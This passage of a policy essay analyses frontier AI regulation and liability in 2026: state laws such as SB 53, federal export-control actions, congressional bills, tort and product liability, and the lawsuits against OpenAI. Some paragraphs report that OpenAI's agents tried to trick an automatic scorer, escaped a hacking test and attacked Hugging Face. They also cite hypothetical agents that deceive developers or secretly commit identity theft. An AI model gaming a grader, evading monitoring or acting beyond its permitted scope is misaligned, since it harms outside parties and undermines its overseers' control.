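| **In force** | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
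| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office |

Illinois followed in summer 2026 with a law on the same template that also requires yearly audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers sell the same models across the country.

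The July attack on Hugging Face is a good test of SB 53's reporting duty, which covers only a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the attack caused none of these. But the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were trying to trick an automatic scorer during a hacking test, so the company may have had a duty to report, though its lawyers could reasonably argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

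A stricter deadline would not have helped much. OpenAI went public the day after it found evidence against its own agents, soon enough to meet even New York's 72-hour deadline. The delay came earlier, while nobody at the company had noticed what its agents were doing, and no reporting deadline starts until somebody notices. The public would not have seen a report either, because both states keep them confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries.

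These state laws leave the most important choices to developers. None of them forbids releasing a dangerous model. A company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and because a state can punish it for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, accuses Anthropic of doing this by writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei has defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

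The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair defence of the first transparency laws, but a weaker reason to stop there. After reading several years of frameworks and incident reports, regulators should know enough to set some minimum standards.

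Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows how much enforcement still relies on older law. Bonta alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a "public nuisance", meaning an interference with rights that the community shares. The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and change them. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, that is also an argument for rules that cover every lab.

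### Federal power without a federal law

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the Trump administration has improvised. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not offer them again until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

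Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's system for AI models amounts to licensing. The argument is persuasive, because once a government has pulled one company's products off the market, its requests to the others are only formally voluntary. But an ordinary licensing law would state what an applicant has to prove, how long the decision may take and where to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

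The Commerce Department removed two leading models from sale without waiting for new legislation, which counters one argument for self-policing, that governments are too slow. It is less clear that the removal made anyone safer, because outsiders do not know what standard the department applied and so cannot judge its decision.

The Federal Trade Commission has also used its existing powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Federal law lets the commission act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and deception is the easier charge when a company has promised more safety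 than it delivered. A developer that openly published a reckless plan would not have deceived anyone, so the commission would have to show that the plan was unfair to consumers, who may not be the people in danger.

### The bills in Congress and the dispute over state laws

The leading proposal for a federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on July 23. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. Large developers would publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, much as they do under the state laws, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. An under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and could change the computing threshold as the technology developed. State attorneys general could request the incident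 reports.

OpenAI supports requiring outside checks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but Congress has been slow. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

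Anthropic wrote a rival draft, which Politico obtained and published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm from failing to block a model.

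Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a month's delay would remove the danger but cost the developer and its customers $300 million. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the delay is worth it. But a judge could decide that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk, and the $300 million is the only cost the draft requires the judge to weigh.

In June, Anthropic lost two products to a government acting without a court, so it had reason to fear that power. Hashim thinks this explains Anthropic's draft bill, but also considers its provisions on company security and on AI that automates research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had turned its published policy ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why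 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

Both bills would override, or preempt, the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. Preemption has held up federal AI policy for years. A June draft from two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. President Trump had already tried to weaken state laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court,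 although KPMG found it unclear whether the task force would target the three frontier laws.

Supporters of preemption want to avoid conflicting state rules. So far the three state laws differ little, since they share definitions and most duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which could add to the differences. A single national rule would be cheaper to follow and would cover all 50 states.

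Opponents of federal preemption worry about trading existing state laws for a federal law that may be weaker and hard to improve. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules. The states' own laws suggest a reasonable compromise, and preemption on those terms would do the public little harm. All three let a developer satisfy some requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois adds that the federal standard must include audits at least as rigorous as its own.

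### Objections and the example of aviation

Aviation regulators have faced most of the problems that people expect AI regulators to face. In the United States, airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

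An AI regulator would have the same shortage of expertise, probably a worse one, because it would compete with developers for staff. Money can ease the problem. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its office, and the latest British budget put £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a government can build a body whose testing developers take seriously. But AI testing doesn't yet have settled standards like those the FAA can use to check a wing, which engineers have refined over decades of accidents. An AI regulator would therefore start by judging the companies' own arguments.

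This dependence makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulator, so that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FAA left much of the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

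The MAX is evidence that regulatory capture is a serious danger, but also that regulation can still work when it happens. Foreign regulators acted when the FAA hesitated, and a separate US body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can criticise the FAA. An AI regulator would also need other bodies that can act independently and criticise it. This is a good argument against a preemption law that would leave a single federal office in charge of everything, particularly when developers are helping to write the bills.

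Some people are more afraid that a government will use its power arbitrarily than that it will be too friendly to industry. Their best evidence is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. A president who can block models could punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor, and firms that depend on official goodwill may stop criticising the government. Aviation regulators address this problem by publishing their standards, giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals. The FAA can ground an aircraft immediately, and the decision can be challenged afterwards. Congress could similarly let the Commerce Department suspend a release for a few weeks and require a court's approval for a longer suspension. This would be faster in an emergency than Anthropic's draft and more predictable than using export controls. It would also be safer than having no law, since the administration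 has already shown that it can block a model without one.

The duties in these laws mostly fall on businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, so small companies have less to fear from them. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it is aimed at only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Similarly, the FAA does not certify the tiny single-seat aircraft that hobbyists fly.

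The greater danger is that the thresholds will exempt too many models. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer matching a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train now will need only a quarter of that in two years, and will escape the American state laws. Californian legislators foresaw this and wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose significant catastrophic risks. They also told a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

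The remaining objection is that developers will move to countries with looser rules. Aircraft makers rarely gain by moving, because a plane must meet the standards of the places where it flies. AI laws can work the same way. The EU's rules apply to any model put on the European market, wherever it was trained, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. Few developers would give up such large markets to avoid publishing a safety framework, but some might to avoid a rule that made them lose a year's lead. A company could also train and use a dangerous model inside a country with no rules, without selling it abroad.

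Only agreement between governments could close that gap, and so far there is little of it. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

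## The case for making those who cause harm pay

A court can make a company pay for harm it has caused even if governments never agree on a limit for AI risk. This legal duty to compensate people is called liability, and its supporters also want it to prevent harm. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful because they expect to bear more of the losses they cause.

### Why liability might work better than rules

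Legislators must agree roughly how dangerous AI is before they can write safety rules, and they currently disagree. Suppose half of them think a model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and the other half think the chance is 0.01%. The expected loss is $100 million to the first group and $100,000 to the second, so only the first would think a $10 million safeguard was worth buying. Both groups could still accept a law that makes the developer pay if the loss occurs. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, puts this first among liability's advantages. A developer that thought the danger was tiny could carry on, but it would be risking its own money.

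Liability also rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of. Once a company has met every rule, it gains little by doing more, unless it has to pay for accidents and so gains from anything that prevents them cheaply. Weil's examples of such precautions include changing a system's basic design, spending more on alignment research and using a model widely inside the company before releasing it.

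Outsiders such as Hugging Face need this protection most because, unlike dissatisfied customers, they cannot switch to a competitor. Weil compares the harm they suffer to pollution, which companies should pay for even when they make something as useful as electricity or steel. He thinks people exaggerate the danger to innovation, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters hope, developers will still want to build it after paying for its risks.

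Liability also needs no new agency. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. Courts in many states apply it, so companies would find it harder to capture than a single regulator, though they can lobby for laws that limit lawsuits. Tort law can also strengthen regulation, because courts treat a breach of safety rules as powerful evidence of carelessness. A violation of SB 53 might therefore help victims win far more in damages than California could collect in penalties.

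### How courts decide what is careless

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) writes that a victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. The victim must show that each point is more likely than not to be true.

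American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. Suppose a $20 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 2%. It prevents 3% of $1 billion, or $30 million a year on average, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the precaution cost $40 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the victims would get nothing if the harm occurred.

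Juries rarely have such figures. They decide what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. An industry's usual practice is evidence of this but is not decisive, because a whole industry can be too lax. Choi suggests that courts might instead treat AI developers like doctors and lawyers, who are negligent only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. This would suit a field in which experts disagree about good practice. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they would largely set the standard by which courts judged them.

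In 2024, van der Merwe and his co-authors imagined a case much like the July break-in. In their example, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Hugging Face would have some advantages in a liability suit. It knows whose agents attacked it, and its chief executive has said that watching agents' logs is elementary.

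Hugging Face would have more trouble showing that it suffered the kind of injury the law usually covers. Courts readily compensate bodily harm and property damage but often reject claims for purely financial loss, partly because such losses can spread without limit. Hugging Face's losses were mostly clean-up costs, so a court might award it little or nothing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes that judges extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. For hacking, judges could draw on the federal law that makes it a crime.

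### What strict liability would change

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. To see the difference, suppose the developer in the example could also make an unusual design change that would cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of harm further, from 2% to 1%. The change would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth making. But no other company has tried it, and no victim's lawyer would know to ask about it.

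| Developer's expected yearly cost, $ millions | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither precaution** | 50 | 50 |
| **The $20 million precaution only** | 20 | 40 |
| **Both precautions** | 25 | 35 |

Under negligence, the developer does best to take only the standard precaution. It spends $20 million, and the victims bear the remaining risk, worth another $20 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer bears that risk itself, so it also pays for the design change.

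Weil expects courts to apply negligence narrowly to AI. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer used well-known safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider for itself whether the system should be built. If a project earned $30 million a year, the developer would make a $10 million profit under negligence but lose $5 million under strict liability, so strict liability would lead it to cancel the project.

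Cancelling is the right decision only if nobody else benefits. Suppose the project also provides $15 million a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for it, such as scientists who build on its results. The project would then be worth doing, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence, which can take account of benefits to outsiders. His argument is strongest for models that people use freely for many purposes, and weaker for an internal hacking test, which can put strangers at risk without benefiting them much.

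American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Frontier AI development might qualify because few companies do it and the potential harm is unusually large. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are reluctant to add activities to the list and seldom apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer after a dangerous object has left its control.

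Legislators could create a narrower rule. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which an AI agent commits a wrong that nobody intended. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The user could not reasonably have known, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay the victims if a human who did the same thing would have been liable, and if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen what the agent did.

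Ramakrishnan proposes the smaller change of treating such behaviour as a malfunction. Victims could then take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find in their favour but would not have to. Many states already have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction, so judges could adopt this one without waiting for a legislature.

### Product liability and its gaps

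Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or the lack of an adequate warning. People often call this strict liability, but in design cases courts commonly weigh the product's risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually decided it was not, unless it was part of a physical object. Even a court that accepted a chatbot as a product might not extend the rule to a model that a company was still testing. Ramakrishnan warns that product liability does not cover a model that escapes from internal testing and causes trouble outside, as one did in July. David Sacks favours product liability, but he would need another rule for that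 incident, which has worried people more than any other this year.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

California's suit over the July break-in resembles a negligence claim. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

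But Bonta is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so he does not need to prove that a particular victim suffered an injury that negligence law would compensate. He is seeking penalties and profits, and according to Xinhua he also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it obtained improperly. The suit might change how OpenAI tests its models, but he is not asking for damages for Hugging Face, which would probably still bear its own clean-up costs.

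The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, at $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead found that the company had misled a million customers and counted each of them the same way, the total would be $5 billion. Boone reported that OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. Bonta filed the suit on November 16, and his claims remain allegations.

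Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and addicted children while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable. The state's claims include deceptive practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict liability for a defective design. Florida wants damages, an order to change the product and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

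Florida's design claim is that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its dangers outweigh its benefits. As evidence of the dangers, the state cites the company's own warnings that AI could cause human extinction. This evidence seems weak because those warnings mostly concern systems more powerful than ChatGPT, and citing them could make other developers more reluctant to speak frankly.

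A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misdescribing its safety, and block new models that lack independent safeguards.

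Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust by being agreeable, then reinforces their delusions, gives them dangerous medical advice and helps some of them plan violence. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, so much may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties, changes to ChatGPT and limits on AI that improves itself.

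OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it offers parental controls, break reminders and extra protections for teenagers. It also told Levy (2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*) that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is a weak defence, because the states are most concerned about a small number of vulnerable people who may use ChatGPT for hours.

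The states have reason to think this approach can work because it worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge added $567 million in August. That month Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle similar claims by nearly every state. But a jury's findings about Instagram and Facebook prove nothing about ChatGPT, and OpenAI can argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects its product's output.

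### The chatbot death cases

Bereaved families have brought the cases that come closest to making a developer compensate victims. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its product had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship and sought damages for negligence, defective design and wrongful death, among other claims. The defendants, who included Google, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on free speech grounds.

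In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling was important for what a family may argue, but it did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. No jury will decide that, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

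In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman over his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They want damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and firmer handling of conversations about self-harm. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

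Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed, including three over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss those three, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack replied in a filing that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

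The shooting cases may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the crime. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly excuse a defendant from liability for a third party's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable, though some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Developers will find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable after publishing safety frameworks about it. However, those frameworks mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks, so they are less useful as evidence that a shooting was foreseeable.

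### The European Union's approach

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, a classification still disputed in American courts. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it was careless. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data.

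The directive also makes these claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can also have it presumed. A developer also remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates.

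The directive has significant limits. Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data they use solely for work, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. AI developers are likely to use this defence often, because nobody fully understands how their models work.

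In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that fall outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's own law, and a business harmed by someone else's AI agent may have a good case in one member state but not in another.

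### Why causation is hard to prove

Victims usually have to show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented their harm. The $20 million precaution in the earlier example passes this test, since cutting the chance of disaster from 5% to 2% would prevent three disasters in every five. Suppose a different precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance only from 5% to 3%. Skipping it is careless because it would prevent $20 million of harm on average. But it would prevent only two disasters in every five, so the developer could admit carelessness and still argue that the harm would probably have happened anyway. If courts accept this argument, the developer has no financial reason to take the precaution.

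Often the victim cannot connect the harm to a developer. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose model it was. In the death cases, the families know which chatbot was involved, but OpenAI can point to the person's earlier illness or distress. Strict liability would not remove this problem, because victims would still have to show that connection.

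Other harms give nobody a good legal claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference and damage to the information people rely on, which may hurt a society badly without injuring any one person in a way a court can measure. Courts are also slow, and most claims settle before a judgment, as Garcia's did, so a developer may wait years to learn what the law requires. For these reasons, and because a company cannot pay for a harm larger than its resources, Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

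### Whether liability discourages investigation

A more troubling objection, from Ramakrishnan, is that liability can discourage developers from finding out what their models have done. Suppose a developer suspects that its agents have broken into other companies' systems. A thorough search of its records would cost $1 million and identify ten victims, each with a good claim for $2 million. Without the search, only one victim would work out who was responsible. The developer would therefore pay $21 million if it searched and $2 million if it didn't.

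The same incentive applies to research on future risks, since a memo about a danger can become evidence that the company knew of it. Florida has already used OpenAI's public warnings against it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. If so, OpenAI behaved as Ramakrishnan would expect of a company facing large claims. Yet Bonta's investigation also led OpenAI to admit the 80 incidents, so legal pressure can make a company more secretive and still force it to disclose facts it would not have volunteered.

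Weil offers a partial reply in a 2025 essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI. He was answering Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and not Ramakrishnan, whose article came later. Frazier doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to handle AI cases. Weil answered that government's lack of expertise is a reason to prefer liability, because it gives companies a financial incentive to use their own. Under strict liability, a developer is liable even for dangers it did not know about, so it has good reason to look for them before they cause harm.

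This argument is persuasive for accidents whose victims would sue anyway. If a model crashes a hospital's computers and everyone knows which model it was, the developer gains nothing from ignorance. The argument is much less persuasive for harm that only the developer can trace. Strict liability may even give the developer more reason not to look for such harm, because it would have to pay for any it found, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

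Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for harm or disclose it. In the example of the ten victims, a court would have to add more than $19 million to the one successful claim to make searching cheaper than not searching. He doubts such reforms would be enough, and concludes that independent experts or officials need the legal power to make sure developers investigate. This is a change from 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

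### Immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure

Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits in return for openness or outside checks. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to shield developers from civil claims over errors their models make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have let private organisations certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence if a model injured someone or damaged property. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

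Immunity would reduce the problem that Ramakrishnan identifies, because a developer with less to fear from lawsuits would be more willing to look for risks and report them. But it would also remove the incentive to take precautions that no auditor requires. In the earlier example, an immune developer would no longer pay for the harm that remained after the $20 million precaution, so it would have no financial reason to spend another $5 million on the unusual design change. Victims would also lose their compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may protect companies that follow the rules, but urge them to do so carefully.

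Ramakrishnan also proposes extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to employ competent, independent investigators. This would encourage audits without taking anything from victims. Suppose a successful claim would normally cost a developer $100 million. An audit would save it $100 million if audited developers were immune, and the same amount if unaudited developers had to pay double. With double damages, though, the victims of an audited developer would still receive their $100 million. The threat of double damages would fail to encourage an audit only if the developer could not pay even the ordinary damages.

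## The case for holding deployers and users responsible

Some people want deployers and users to carry most of the responsibility for harm from AI, because a general-purpose model does little until somebody decides what to use it for, and whoever makes that decision controls much of the risk. The lawsuits against OpenAI instead treat the developer as the party that caused the harm.

### One model, countless uses

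Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in a thousand. A recipe website and a pharmacy each use it to answer a million questions a year, so each passes on about a thousand mistakes. If a recipe mistake costs $10 and a dosing mistake costs $50,000, the same model does $10,000 of harm on the website and $50 million at the pharmacy. The pharmacy knows that patients will act on the answers, and it can have a pharmacist check them or decide not to use AI. If the developer had to make the model safe enough for the pharmacy, the recipe website would pay for safety it does not need.

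BSA, the software industry's trade body, makes a moderate version of this argument in *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*. It wants the law to hold each company accountable for what it can control. Developers can assess the risks that arise in training, while deployers best understand how people use a system. BSA accepts that both should have a duty to take reasonable care, but opposes strict liability. It argues that nobody should blame a bakery's egg supplier if the bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill.

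The egg example helps BSA less than it seems to, because although cooks can prevent the illness, suppliers can prevent much of it too. Undercooked eggs are dangerous mainly because some contain salmonella, and British farmers greatly reduced that risk by vaccinating hens. In 2017 Britain's food regulator decided that even pregnant women could safely eat runny eggs from farms in the main vaccination scheme.

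The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) goes further in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. It wants courts to presume that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overturn the presumption if the developer was clearly at fault, for example by designing the product for wrongdoing. The firm thinks prosecuting fraud prevents more fraud than making every toolmaker write an assessment of how fraudsters might use its tool. It also worries that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford audits and long lawsuits.

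Both organisations have an interest in the outcome. BSA represents companies that sell AI to other businesses, and a16z invests in AI start-ups. The firm acknowledges its stake but says that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe products destroyed public trust. That is a fair point about scandals that would hurt the whole market, but it is less reassuring about harm to outsiders that never becomes a scandal.

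### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge, offered a more neutral way to settle such disputes in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, and therefore to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. For AI, that party may be the deployer, the user or the developer, depending on what went wrong.

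In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada then refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected that argument.

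Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's answer. But if 100,000 customers each spent five minutes checking such answers, they would spend more than 8,000 hours in total. A company that supplied chatbots to many airlines would have to learn each airline's fare rules. Air Canada, the deployer, had written the policy and could test its chatbot against it, so it could prevent the error at the lowest cost.

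A criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails could avoid the harm at no cost by not committing the fraud. Under the principle, responsibility therefore falls first on the user, as a16z wants. But many fraudsters are abroad, anonymous or penniless, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter them. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff allowed for this problem in a 1972 article by looking for the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison.

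If the law cannot reach the criminal, the developer is usually the next party considered for liability. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and prevents $5 million of fraud. It is worth having if it also blocks $2 million worth of legitimate work, but not if it blocks $6 million worth. a16z concedes that developers and deployers are better placed than users to change a product's design, but it expects many such changes to be too broad. Whether a particular filter is too broad depends on how much useful work it would block.

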